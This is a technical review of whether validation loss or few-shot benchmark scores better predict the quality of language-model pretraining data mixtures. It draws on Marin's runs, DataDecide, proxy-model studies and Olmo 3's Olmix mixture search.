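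Loss can also rise at the end of training for reasons unrelated to data. In Marin's *898 Tootsie Soft-Raccoon*, the team lowered the cooled model's learning rate tenfold again. Loss fell for most of the run, then began to rise slowly, even though the model performed better after fine-tuning. The team traced the problem to the last layer, whose weights were growing out of control. They tested this explanation by adding a small penalty on the size of the layer's outputs, which fixed the problem.

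### When the held-out text stops resembling the training text

The first mechanism that can separate loss from ability follows from the definition of loss. If q is the distribution of the held-out text and p the distribution that the model predicts, then the expected loss is

loss = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The entropy H(q) measures how unpredictable the text is and is the same for every model. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions, p, are from the distribution of the held-out text, q. It is zero only if p and q are identical. Training moves p towards the training mixture, and a cooldown lets it get closer. If developers change the mixture at that point, p may move away from q even as the model's fit to its new training text improves.

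A smaller share of C4-like text would not explain a large rise in C4 loss, at least in an ideal model. Suppose that a fraction k of the mixture's documents has the same distribution as C4. A model that had learned the mixture perfectly would assign each C4 document at least k times the probability that a perfect model of C4 alone would assign, so its extra loss would be at most ln(1/k) for the entire document. If k is 1%, this is 4.6 nats, or 0.009 per token for a 500-token document. A larger rise suggests that the new mixture contains almost no text in C4's form, or that the model has limited capacity and is losing its ability to predict such text.

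### Trailing spaces and answer formats

Marin has firmer evidence that formatting alone can raise the loss. During the first 2.7 trillion tokens, it regularly lowered the learning rate for a short time to check the model's progress, then raised it again. These decays initially lasted 1,000 steps out of every 10,000. After step 200,000 they lasted 2,000 out of every 20,000, and the longer decays lowered the loss on C4, Wikipedia and scientific papers. But the loss rose markedly on tweets, Reddit comments and 4chan posts.

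The team found that documents in some of these sets always ended with a space, but Marin's training documents did not. The longer decay lowered the probability the model gave to that ending. Most of the affected losses began to fall again after the initial jump.

A single character can noticeably change the average loss on a short document. As a hypothetical example, suppose that the model gives the final space a probability of 1 in 1,000 before the decay and 1 in 100,000 afterwards. The loss on that token rises from 6.9 to 11.5. This raises the average loss by 0.15 in a tweet of 30 tokens, which could hide a real improvement on the other 29, but by less than 0.005 in an article of 1,000 tokens.

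Formatting can also affect few-shot scores. Marin later trained a 32-billion-parameter model with much the same recipe and accidentally included test questions from GSM8K in the cooldown. With the standard prompt, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison, even though the leak should have raised its score. The solved examples in that prompt have special tags around each calculation, but the leaked copies did not. The team concluded that the model had learned to predict the questions without tags and so assigned the standard prompt a very low probability. The score looked much more reasonable with a prompt in the format of the leaked copies.

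Marin went back to the checkpoint from before the cooldown, replaced the contaminated mathematics, fixed a fault in how it shuffled the data and later added more code. GSM8K rose from 54.7% to 69.1%, and the average over 19 benchmarks rose from 63.0% to 65.2%. The validation losses also improved, so the same run was better on both measures, though several changes contributed to the result.

### A small part of the average

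Loss can also miss an improvement because it gives every token equal weight. A few-shot benchmark depends on a handful of answer tokens, which are a tiny part of any ordinary held-out text. Suppose that answers to questions make up 0.2% of the tokens. A new mixture lowers the loss on them from 1.5 to 1.0 and raises the loss on all other tokens by 0.01. The average loss then changes by

0.998 × 0.01 − 0.002 × 0.5 ≈ +0.009

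The new mixture has a slightly higher validation loss. But the probability of a one-token answer has risen from e^(−1.5) = 0.22 to e^(−1.0) = 0.37, which could easily turn many wrong answers into right ones. Despite this improvement, the average loss increases if the loss on the other tokens rises by more than 0.001.

This arithmetic shows how a model can improve at answering questions while its loss gets worse, but it does not prove that this happened in Marin's cooldowns. The retrospective does not report a separate loss for answer tokens.

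### Equal loss in unequal models

Before these runs, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that models with practically the same loss can differ in how well they adapt to other tasks. They generated artificial text from a random grammar, so they knew the true probability of every token and the lowest loss any model could reach. They trained models to fill in missing tokens, then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to identify features of the grammar.

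| Model | Loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm other tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table of true probabilities has the lowest possible loss and the worst accuracy, because it contains only the predictions. A trained network also has to represent the structure behind those predictions, which the classifier can use. Accuracy kept improving when training continued after the loss had stopped falling. Larger models were also more accurate than smaller ones with almost the same loss.

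Their explanation is flatness. If one shifts every parameter at random with variance σ², the loss near a minimum rises by about

½σ² · tr(H)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and tr(H) is the sum of its diagonal entries. A flat minimum has a small tr(H). In one comparison it was 8.0 for the ordinary model and 19.3 for the deliberately harmed one. The researchers also proved that for plain gradient descent on random batches, the noise in the gradients slowly moves a model from sharp minima towards flatter ones.

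In their theorem, this drift takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η², where η is the learning rate. If the result carried over to real language models, cutting the rate tenfold would slow the drift a hundredfold, so a cooldown would lower the loss while almost stopping this other kind of improvement. That is doubtful, because the theorem applies to models that have already reached the lowest possible loss, and real language models do not. The experiments also used classifiers and fine-tuning, not few-shot prompts, and varied the training procedure instead of the data. They show that models with equal loss can differ in ability, but not that this often misleads developers comparing mixtures.

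*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied the strength of weight decay and found a related effect in more realistic models. Among the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, the one with the lowest loss (2.609) did worse on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning than two others with losses of 2.621 and 2.706. In many of the study's other comparisons, lower loss did go with better results.

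### Two studies from 2026

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, report a clear split between loss and accuracy when the timing of data changes. They pretrained and midtrained a 0.76-billion-parameter model, then trained it on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own correct solutions. During this last stage they mixed in midtraining text, averaging 0.5% of the tokens, and varied when it appeared. The table shows the change in loss on held-out midtraining text and the single-attempt accuracy on two programming and two mathematics tests.

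| Share of midtraining text | Change in loss | Programming | Mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising from 0 to 1% | −0.0872 | 16.3% | 24.0% | 40.2% |
| Constant at 0.5% | −0.0871 | 16.5% | 24.3% | 40.0% |
| Falling from 1% to 0 at the end | −0.0833 | 17.8% | 24.7% | 40.0% |
| Falling from 2% to 0 halfway | −0.0634 | 18.9% | 24.8% | 40.1% |

Programming accuracy ranks the four schedules in exactly the opposite order to loss. Mathematics accuracy does too, though its range is less than a point, and MMLU hardly changes. The schedule with the worst loss had stopped using midtraining text halfway through, so the model had more time to drift away from it. The first two losses are practically equal, so the perfect reversal is slightly less impressive than it looks.

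Song and colleagues also compared seven constant shares of midtraining text, from 0 to 5%. The loss fell with each increase. Ranking the seven models by loss orders 20 of the 21 pairs correctly for MMLU but only 2 for programming, which is far worse than guessing.

A likely reason is that loss and single-attempt accuracy measure different things. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 16.5% of the programming problems in a single attempt and 44.7% within 32 attempts. After reinforcement learning without any midtraining text, it solved 20.3% and 44.6%. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already solve, but could solve hardly any new ones. Its loss on the midtraining text rose by 0.074, as expected if it now concentrated its probability on fewer ways of writing. Adding midtraining text reversed both changes.

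This was reinforcement learning at a constant learning rate, so the split does not depend on a cooldown. But developers cannot ignore loss altogether, because in another experiment a large rise in loss clearly reflected damage. Song and colleagues trained a small model only on logic puzzles after pretraining. Its loss on ordinary text rose from 2.54 to at least 4.1, depending on the settings, and its average on five general benchmarks fell from 42.4% to 38.5% or lower.

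Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found better agreement between loss and benchmark accuracy. They trained models of 150 million parameters for many passes over the same 75 million tokens of web text. Some runs replaced a few input tokens with random ones ("noise"), some presented half of the texts backwards ("reversal"), and some trained the model to predict tokens further ahead ("look-ahead"). The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks, without solved examples in the prompt. Accuracy was measured after a learning-rate decay for every model except the reversal-only one, which the decay did not improve.

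| Change to training | Validation loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% noise, reversal and look-ahead | 3.792 | 42.9% |
| Reversal and look-ahead | 3.824 | 42.1% |
| 15% noise | 3.826 | 42.5% |
| Look-ahead | 3.870 | 43.3% |
| 15% noise and reversal | 3.884 | 41.2% |
| 15% noise and look-ahead | 3.909 | 41.2% |
| Reversal | 3.910 | 42.5% |
| None | 4.000 | 41.0% |

All seven altered models had lower loss and higher average accuracy than the unaltered one. The rank correlation over all eight models is about 0.59, but it drops to about 0.4 without the unaltered model. The result therefore supports the broad claim that a clearly lower loss helps, but offers little guidance for choosing among the better candidates.

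Even the broad claim rests on scores close to chance. Guessing on the five benchmarks would average 40%, and no model scored above 43.3%. COPA, one of the five, has only 100 questions and accounts for much of the variation. Without it, the averages lie between 38.4% and 39.7%, and the combination of 15% noise and look-ahead falls slightly below the unaltered model. *DataFlex* (2026) shows how unstable rankings can be when scores are this low. On a dataset of 6 billion tokens, DoReMi had the lowest overall perplexity, while another method had the best MMLU score, at 26.04%. On 30 billion tokens, DoReMi had the best MMLU score, and the other method had lower perplexity on most sources.

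The two 2026 studies differ mainly in what varied between the models. In the augmentation study, every model trained on the same web text, and the researchers measured loss on more text of the same kind. A lower loss therefore meant that a model had learned more from the same material. Song and colleagues varied how much midtraining text their models trained on and when, then measured loss on that kind of text. Their loss partly reflected how recently and how often a model had trained on similar documents, which had little to do with whether the programs it wrote worked.

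Developers comparing data mixtures are usually in the second situation, because changing the mixture also changes how closely the training text resembles the held-out set. This problem affected Marin's C4 loss in both cooldowns.

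## DataDecide and how often each signal picks the better data

Marin's runs show that loss and few-shot scores can rank datasets differently, but not how often either one leads to the wrong choice. Measuring that takes full-size training runs on many datasets, including the ones a developer would reject. Magnusson and colleagues did this at a modest scale for the DataDecide suite, training models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora with three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models.

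Each full model was trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so training a 10-million-parameter model takes about 0.01% of the compute needed for a 1-billion-parameter one. DataDecide ranks the 25 corpora by the largest models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks and treats this as the true ranking. It measures decision accuracy over the 300 possible pairs of corpora.

DataDecide compares benchmark accuracy with several versions of answer likelihood. It doesn't test loss on ordinary held-out text, so it can't show whether RegMix's signal or Microsoft's picks better data. Most of its 25 datasets are whole corpora, such as C4, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM with stricter quality filters, and the broad Dolma collection with or without its code. Only three are graded mixtures of DCLM and Dolma, with 25, 50 and 75% DCLM.

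### Which benchmarks small models can predict

Ranking the corpora by the accuracy of 150-million-parameter models gave the right order for about 80% of pairs, at roughly 2% of the target's compute. Decision accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several model sizes and extrapolating to 1 billion parameters. None of the eight beat ranking the corpora at one size with the same compute, although extrapolation could in principle detect that one corpus will overtake another.

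Unfinished runs ranked the corpora as accurately as finished runs of smaller models that had used the same compute. The earlier warning about comparing checkpoints in the middle of training doesn't apply here, because all 25 models had the same learning rate at any given step.

Results varied widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. On ARC Easy, a set of simpler science questions, even tiny models ranked the corpora well. Ranking them well on HellaSwag took far more compute. On BoolQ, the only proxies that did better than guessing were unfinished runs of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves.

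Answer likelihood helped most on tests where small models score near chance. With about 0.01% of the target model's compute, it correctly predicted more than 80% of the pairwise results on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP. Small models' accuracy was almost useless for predicting results on the two programming tests.

At small sizes, the best versions were the plain probability of the correct answer and, more surprisingly, the total probability of all the options. The total can't measure whether a model picks the right option, but Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it measures how much text from the benchmark's subject area the model was trained on. Close to the target size, accuracy and the versions that penalise wrong answers became better guides than these raw probabilities. Developers should therefore prefer the raw probabilities when their budget is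 very small, but not when they can train proxies almost as large as the final model.

Heineman and colleagues used the same models to compare accuracy with bits per byte on the correct answers. The table shows how often the 150-million-parameter models ranked a pair of corpora in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models.

| Benchmark | Accuracy at both sizes | Bits per byte at both sizes |
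|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 93% | 93% |
| MMLU | 89% | 92% |
| ARC-Challenge | 83% | 95% |
| HellaSwag | 74% | 95% |
| TriviaQA | 68% | 85% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 60% | 62% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55% | 80% |
| MATH | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K | 46% | 77% |

The much better figures in the right-hand column show that corpora keep their order by bits per byte as models grow, but they don't show that bits per byte predicts accuracy. For mathematics, Magnusson and colleagues found that answer probability in small models predicted answer probability in large ones more than 80% of the time, yet predicted the large models' accuracy hardly better than chance. The large models, at 1 billion parameters, solve very few such problems, so their ranking of corpora by accuracy may itself be mostly noise. A developer who wants a large model to be good at mathematics therefore can't learn from this experiment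 whether the likelihood ranking is the right one.

### How good a choice 80% guarantees

A proxy can have high decision accuracy and still rank the worst corpus first. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026), an audit of how well such measures protect against bad decisions, makes this point about DataDecide. If a proxy puts the worst of the 25 corpora first but orders the other 24 correctly, it gets only the 24 pairs that involve the worst corpus wrong, so its decision accuracy is 276 out of 300, or 92%. None of the 13 smaller model sizes had a decision accuracy above 89% when the corpora were ranked by accuracy. Decision accuracy alone therefore can't rule out that the top-ranked corpus is the worst one, which in DataDecide scores 7.6 points below the best.

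This is a worst case. In the same audit, model sizes with higher decision accuracy tended to pick corpora closer to the best (rank correlation 0.82). But a developer who trains on only the proxy's top candidate should also check how far it falls short of the best corpus.

The 7.6-point range also helps to explain why DataDecide is only indirect evidence about ratios. With 25 corpora, neighbours in the ranking are on average 0.3 points apart, while the best and worst are far apart. If two corpora differ by δ points and each proxy score has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the chance of ranking them correctly is

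Φ( δ / (σ√2) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a made-up σ of 0.5 points, a proxy gets a two-point difference right 99.8% of the time and a 0.3-point difference only 66% of the time. Many of DataDecide's correct decisions probably concern pairs that differ a lot. A team deciding between 20% and 25% code faces much smaller differences, and should expect a success rate well below 80% from a proxy of the same size.

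### Spread between models, variation between checkpoints

The signal-to-noise ratio that Heineman and colleagues proposed applies this comparison of gaps and noise to any benchmark. Its two parts are:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across models trained on different data

noise = standard deviation / mean score, across the last few checkpoints of one run

Neither the variation between checkpoints nor the gap between corpora predicted decision accuracy well on its own. HellaSwag scores barely change between checkpoints, but the corpora score so close together that their ranking is still uncertain. ARC-Challenge scores vary more between checkpoints, but the corpora's scores are also further apart.

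The noise a developer cares about is how much the score would change if the whole run were repeated. Variation between checkpoints only approximates this, but it is useful because the checkpoints already exist. To test the approximation, Heineman and colleagues trained ten more models with different starting parameters and ten with the data in a different order. Benchmarks that varied more between those runs also varied more between checkpoints (R² of 0.82 and 0.86 for the two sets of runs).

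The simplest remedy is to average scores over several checkpoints. For 60-million-parameter proxies judged by bits per byte, this raised the decision accuracy of the 30-task average from 68.9% to 70.7%. Averaging the large models' scores over checkpoints as well raised it to 71.3%. On individual benchmarks, decision accuracy mostly changed by less than a percentage point, and on a few, such as SocialIQA, it fell slightly.

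Averaging can matter much more for an individual comparison. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether models benefit from reading artificial bracket sequences before ordinary text. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, one 500-million-parameter model was 2.93 points ahead of its control at the last checkpoint, but 0.28 points behind on average over the last six checkpoints.

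*MaP* (2025), a framework for evaluating models during pretraining, averages the parameters of neighbouring checkpoints instead of their scores. Merging four checkpoints this way raised the rank correlation between training progress and the score on AGIEval, a collection of school and professional exams, from 0.58 to 0.85. This makes progress within one run easier to see, but it doesn't by itself prove that two datasets will keep their order at a larger scale.

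Another remedy is to choose better questions. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and found that the top 16 gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than the full test. They suspected that the noisy subjects contain more faulty questions. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions have errors, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Chance alone would put about seven there, so the evidence is weak.

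Dropping noisy tests loses information when they measure something the others don't. For midtraining, *Olmo 3* removed CRUXEval, which asks models to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, from the average but continued to track it separately.

### When better loss doesn't predict better scores

DataDecide's proxies predict only an order. Developers also fit scaling laws that predict the score itself, often by relating validation loss to accuracy. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of such laws, which used curves of the form

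error = ε − k · exp(−γ · loss)

Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the others, they fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to fit, or showed no trend. This makes scores hard to forecast, but it is less of a problem for the simpler method of ranking corpora at one size, since two corpora can keep their order even if neither follows a smooth curve.

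Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of validation set can change which pretraining data looks better at a given loss. They compared the earlier study's models, some trained on C4, which is web text, and others on RedPajama, which also includes code. On HellaSwag, the two groups had the same scores at the same C4 loss. When loss was measured on a collection of 100 programming languages instead, the models trained on C4 scored much higher at the same loss. On CoQA, which tests answering questions in a conversation, the models trained on RedPajama scored higher at the same C4 loss but lower at the same loss on code.

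The likely reason is the same as for Marin's C4 results. Training on RedPajama's code lowers a model's loss on programs but does little for its HellaSwag score. A model trained on C4 has to be larger or train for longer to reach the same loss on code, so when models are matched by their loss on code, the C4 model is better at everything else.

In the published version, Lourie and colleagues conclude that developers cannot compare data mixtures by validation loss at all. Their example, which has two corpora and two tasks, doesn't support so broad a claim. RegMix compared mixtures by loss, and the one it chose scored higher on benchmarks than the default weights, but only after Liu and colleagues had found a held-out text on which loss tracked those benchmarks.

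Results on the same task can also differ between studies. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy both rose and fell as loss decreased in the older study but improved steadily in DataDecide's models. The older study used fewer answer options per question, among other differences. BoolQ accuracy showed no trend in the DataDecide models that Lourie and colleagues evaluated, but those models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one.

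Several later papers are more optimistic. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip loss and fit the logarithm of accuracy directly to the training budget. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a simple power law fit the results on several popular benchmarks, for models of up to 17 billion parameters and two data mixtures. It extrapolated better than predicting loss and then using it to predict accuracy, because the errors of those two steps add up. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares ways of stretching a limited supply of text. Its runs all fell on a single curve of validation loss against benchmark results, whatever the method or model size. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) predicts accuracy on 14 benchmarks with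 low error by using several validation losses rather than the loss on one held-out text.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, offer a rule that reconciles much of this. Models with equal loss have similar abilities, even if their designs differ, as long as they were pretrained on the same data. When the data differ, equal loss no longer implies similar abilities. The rule is probably too strict, since it would not predict the single curve for different ways of stretching data, but it fits the C4 and RedPajama example well.

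Even when validation loss correctly shows that a data change helps, it can badly misjudge how much. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) adds text in a second language when training models for a language with little text. Measured by validation loss in the first language, the added text was equivalent to having two to three times as much unique text in that language. The equivalent was two to 13 times as much when measured by benchmark accuracy, and the gap between the two estimates widened as models grew.

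### Proxy runs with a smaller learning rate

DataDecide trained all models of a given size with the same learning rate, regardless of corpus. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that datasets should instead be compared by the best model each produces after tuning. Their reason is that a developer will tune the learning rate for whichever dataset they choose.

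A small change in learning rate can reverse the ranking of two datasets. At one learning rate, a 125-million-parameter model trained on DCLM had lower validation loss and higher average accuracy on five benchmarks than one trained on a more strictly deduplicated version. A slightly higher learning rate reversed both results.

A single training step illustrates why. If g is the gradient on the training data, v the gradient on the validation text, H the curvature of the validation loss and η the learning rate, then the validation loss changes by about

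−η · (v·g) + ½η² · gᵀHg

The first term is the benefit of moving in a direction that suits the validation text. The second is usually a penalty for taking too large a step, and it grows with the square of the learning rate. In an invented example, dataset A has a v·g of 1.0 and a gᵀHg of 12, while dataset B has 0.8 and 4. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0094 and B by 0.0078. The order switches at a learning rate of 0.05, and at 0.1 A lowers the loss by 0.04 and B by 0.06.

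Wang and colleagues recommend training proxies at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, where the second term hardly matters. They tested this on 23 data recipes, which form 253 pairs. Ten of the recipes were mixtures of the Pile, including four that kept 70% Pile-CC and divided the rest between Stack Exchange and ArXiv in different ratios. Six mixed cleaner and messier web pages in different ratios, and the other seven were well-known web corpora and deduplicated versions of one of them. For each recipe, the researchers separately tuned the settings of the larger models, which had up to 1 billion parameters. The study took more than 20,000 training runs.

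With standard learning rates, three kinds of small proxy ranked the recipes by loss on the Pile with a correlation below 0.75. With rates well under 10⁻⁴, the correlation was above 0.92 for all three, and rankings by benchmark accuracy generally improved too. A developer who used a standard rate and trusted only the proxy's top few candidates could end up with a final loss more than 0.25 higher than the best recipe's, which is a very large gap.

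The one-step calculation explains why rankings flip, but not why the ranking at a tiny learning rate should match the ranking after tuning. In the example above, the two differ. A lowers the loss by 0.042 at its best rate of about 0.083, while B lowers it by 0.08 at its best rate of 0.2, so B ranks first after tuning even though A ranks first at a tiny rate. The support for the method comes from the experiments and from a theorem about random-feature models, which are simple networks in which only the last layer learns. Wang and colleagues prove that a wide enough random-feature model trained at a small enough rate very probably ranks two datasets as an infinitely wide one would.

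The choice of held-out text also matters as much with this method as before. Wang and colleagues explain that at a tiny learning rate, the ranking mostly reflects how similar the training data are to the validation data. Their experiments covered a single pass over the data, and they name repeated data and mixture changes during training as open problems. Both are common in midtraining, so the result can't be applied directly there.

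### Scoring models on an expert's solution

Small models can't solve hard problems, so rBridge, a method from *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025), measures how well they predict a strong language model's solutions. The strong model writes out its reasoning for each benchmark question, and rBridge computes the small model's loss on every token of that text. It multiplies each token's loss by a weight that depends on how confident the strong model was in that token. The weights are meant to make phrasing and formatting count less than steps of the argument.

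On DataDecide, rBridge reached a decision accuracy of 80.8% with proxies of under 100 million parameters. It matched the best of five older measures with 100 to 733 times less compute. Those figures average only two benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, because harder reasoning tests were too noisy at this scale.

In another experiment, Koh and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter model to track how a 13-billion-parameter model improved over a long run on one dataset. Across six benchmarks, the small model's accuracy explained 30% of the variation in the large model's scores, its loss on the benchmarks' own answers explained 49%, and rBridge explained 87%. Loss on the written reasoning without the weights also explained 87%, so nearly all of the improvement came from replacing short answers with full explanations.

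Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, extend the idea beyond loss. Suppose an expert's solution contains the line "12 × 15 = 180". When the model has read as far as the equals sign, a program records how much probability it gives to "180", whether "180" is its first choice or among its top five, and how widely it spreads its probability over other tokens. There are ten such statistics. The program averages each one over the last 1,000 tokens of the solution:

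proxy = Σ wₜmₜ / Σ wₜ

where mₜ is the statistic at token t and wₜ its weight. Eight weighting schemes, some of which emphasise rare tokens or places where the model is uncertain, give 80 measures in total. The model never has to write anything, so one pass over each solution is enough.

Patel and colleagues first ranked 18 reasoning models on six difficult tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. The table shows each measure's average rank correlation with the models' actual scores on tests not used to choose or fit the measures.

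| Measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Loss on web text | 0.36 |
| rBridge | 0.33 |
| One of the 80 measures | 0.54 |
| Weighted sum of three measures | 0.78 |
| Learned weights for all 80 measures | 0.81 |

The figure of 0.36 is weak evidence against choosing mixtures by loss. The 18 models come from six families, range from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and had all gone through post-training of various kinds. Song and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments showed that post-training can raise a model's loss on ordinary text while improving its reasoning. Models trained on candidate mixtures within one project share an architecture and a training procedure, so their losses reflect far fewer irrelevant differences.

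The 0.81 also comes from weights fitted to benchmark scores, while the web-text loss behind the 0.36 was not fitted to anything. Patel and colleagues fitted the weights on four of the tests, using a random 60% of the models, and then ranked all 18 models on the other two. Many of the ranked models had therefore been used to set the weights, and a model that is good at four reasoning tests is usually good at two more. The single measure, at 0.54, is a closer comparison, though Patel and colleagues chose it by benchmark scores too.

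Their second experiment, on pretraining data, scored DataDecide's small models on explanations by Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. The best measure was how often Llama's next token was among the small model's top five, with more weight on common tokens. It ordered more than 85% of the dataset pairs correctly with about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. Ranking by the small models' benchmark accuracy needed about 10,000 times more compute, over a tenth of the target's, to do as well.

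That is an enormous saving, but Patel and colleagues picked the measure from the 80 after seeing the results, and a different one did best in each of their experiments. A developer who had to choose one before testing new corpora would probably do somewhat worse. Patel and colleagues compared the measure with benchmark accuracy and rBridge but not with loss on web text, so the experiment doesn't show whether a RegMix-style signal would have ranked the same 25 corpora worse, or by how much.

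## Olmo 3 and mixtures fitted to benchmark answers

The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 in 2025, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Its developers wanted a pretraining mixture that would do well on benchmarks, but they planned to search with proxy models about as small as RegMix's, and models that small solve almost no mathematics or programming problems. As a compromise, they measured how well each proxy predicts the correct answers to benchmark questions, which is a validation loss on held-out text from the tasks they care about. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the search method and tests its main design choices.

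### What the target measures

For each task, a program gives the proxy a prompt, usually with three to five solved examples, and records the proxy's bits per byte on the correct answer. The correct answer is the answer text in question answering and a human-written solution in mathematics and programming. The program ignores wrong options and does not run any code.

Chen and colleagues minimise the equally weighted average over 52 tasks. Nineteen of the tasks test programming, and 18 of those, more than a third of the target, are versions of the MBPP collection in different programming languages. The choice of tasks matters as much here as the choice of held-out text does in RegMix. According to *Olmo 3*, switching to tests that emphasised question answering, mathematics or code produced mixtures that favoured those skills.

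The Olmo 3 team kept question-and-answer pairs and chat data out of pretraining, partly because such text affects benchmark results so strongly that it could hide differences between other sources. Leaked test questions are a separate risk, because a source that contains benchmark answers would get too large a share of the mixture. The team concentrated on removing leaked questions from the midtraining data.

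### From proxies to a mixture

With m sources, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw random mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate shares that add up to one. Centre it on the natural proportions, meaning each source's share of the available tokens.
2. Train a proxy of 30 million parameters on each mixture for 3 billion tokens, and measure its bits per byte on every task.
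3. For each task i, fit the formula fᵢ(p) = cᵢ + exp(Aᵢ · p), where p is the vector of shares.
4. Find the mixture that minimises the average of all fᵢ(p) plus λ · KL(p ‖ p₀), with no share pⱼ above kNⱼ/R.

The formula in step 3 is Ye and colleagues' mixing law with a benchmark task in place of a kind of held-out text. Aᵢ has one coefficient per source. Ye and colleagues' scale factor in front of the exponential is unnecessary because the shares add up to one, so adding the same number to every coefficient has the same effect.

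In step 4, p₀ is the natural mixture, and the Kullback–Leibler term grows as p moves away from it. The cap limits repetition. Nⱼ is the number of unique tokens in source j, R is the length of the final run, and k is the largest number of epochs the developer will accept.

As an invented example, take 450 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of code, so that the natural mixture has 10% code. Let x be the share of code, and suppose the proxies give these two formulas:

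question answering = 0.5 + exp(−1.2(1 − x) − 0.4x)

programming = 0.3 + exp(−0.2(1 − x) − 2.0x)

| Mixture | Share of code | Question answering | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10% | 0.826 | 0.984 | 0.905 |
| Lowest predicted average | 70% | 1.026 | 0.534 | 0.780 |
| With the penalty (λ = 0.05) | 51% | 0.953 | 0.626 | 0.790 |
| With the penalty and the cap | 20% | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.862 |

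If 50 billion tokens of code are repeated at most four times, they can make up at most 4 × 50/1,000 = 20% of a 1-trillion-token run, and this limit sets code's final share. All three alternatives do worse than the natural mixture on question answering, but the average improves because programming gains more than question answering loses.

### How small the proxies can be, and how many it takes

Chen and colleagues tested the design on web pages from DCLM, which they divided into 24 topics. They evaluated the resulting mixtures mainly by training models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens.

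Proxies with 1 million parameters ranked mixtures poorly. Their correlation with the larger models was 0.73, compared with about 0.89 or higher for proxies with at least 15 million parameters. This seems to contradict RegMix, but Chen and colleagues noticed that RegMix's published code for a 1-million-parameter model builds one closer to 15 million. Most of the discrepancy probably arises because RegMix leaves embeddings out of its parameter count. By the usual estimate of 12 × layers × width², the 15-million-parameter proxy has about 1.6 million parameters outside its embeddings, and the 1-million-parameter proxy has about 12,000.

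The number of proxies needed grows in proportion to the number of sources. With m sources, each task's formula has m + 1 unknowns, so fitting it takes at least m + 1 proxies. With three times that many, the error was close to zero for 6, 12, 18 and 24 topics. For 24 topics this means 75 proxies, which together take about 0.02% of the compute for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

The best regression depended on the number of proxies. With 25, a formula built from power laws predicted held-out mixtures best. With 75 or more, the exponential formula predicted them best, and it also led to the best final mixture. LightGBM, which RegMix uses, needed more than 118 runs for a good fit. This may explain why earlier papers each recommended a different regression.

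The table shows three other choices. The last column is the average bits per byte of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting mixture.

| Choice | Option | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| What each formula predicts | One task | 0.765 |
| | One group of tasks | 0.777 |
| | The average of all tasks | 0.774 |
| Centre of the random mixtures | Natural proportions | 0.765 |
| | A mixture known to be good | 0.763 |
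| | A mixture known to be bad | 0.797 |
| Where the repetition cap applies | Final search only | 0.765 |
| | Proxies only | 0.775 |
| | Both | 0.786 |

Chen and colleagues give no error estimates for these figures, so differences of about 0.01 are weak evidence. Still, letting the proxies break the cap makes sense, because a wider range of mixtures gives the regression more information. Applying the cap only to the proxies also failed to enforce it in the final mixture, which would have repeated one topic five times instead of four.

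The penalty in step 4 helps for a different reason. The formulas contain errors, and the mixture with the lowest predicted loss tends to be one whose loss they underestimate. Without the penalty, the search chose that mixture, and the 1-billion-parameter model trained on it did worse than one trained on the mixture with λ = 0.05.

### When a source changes late

During development, a team may add, remove or clean up a dataset, or split one into topics. Chen and colleagues avoid repeating the whole search by freezing the ratios among the unchanged sources and treating them as a single source. For example, if three sources have shares of 25%, 25% and 50% and the team adds a fourth, the new search only has to divide the mixture between the original three as a block and the fourth. If the block gets 40%, the final shares are 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%.

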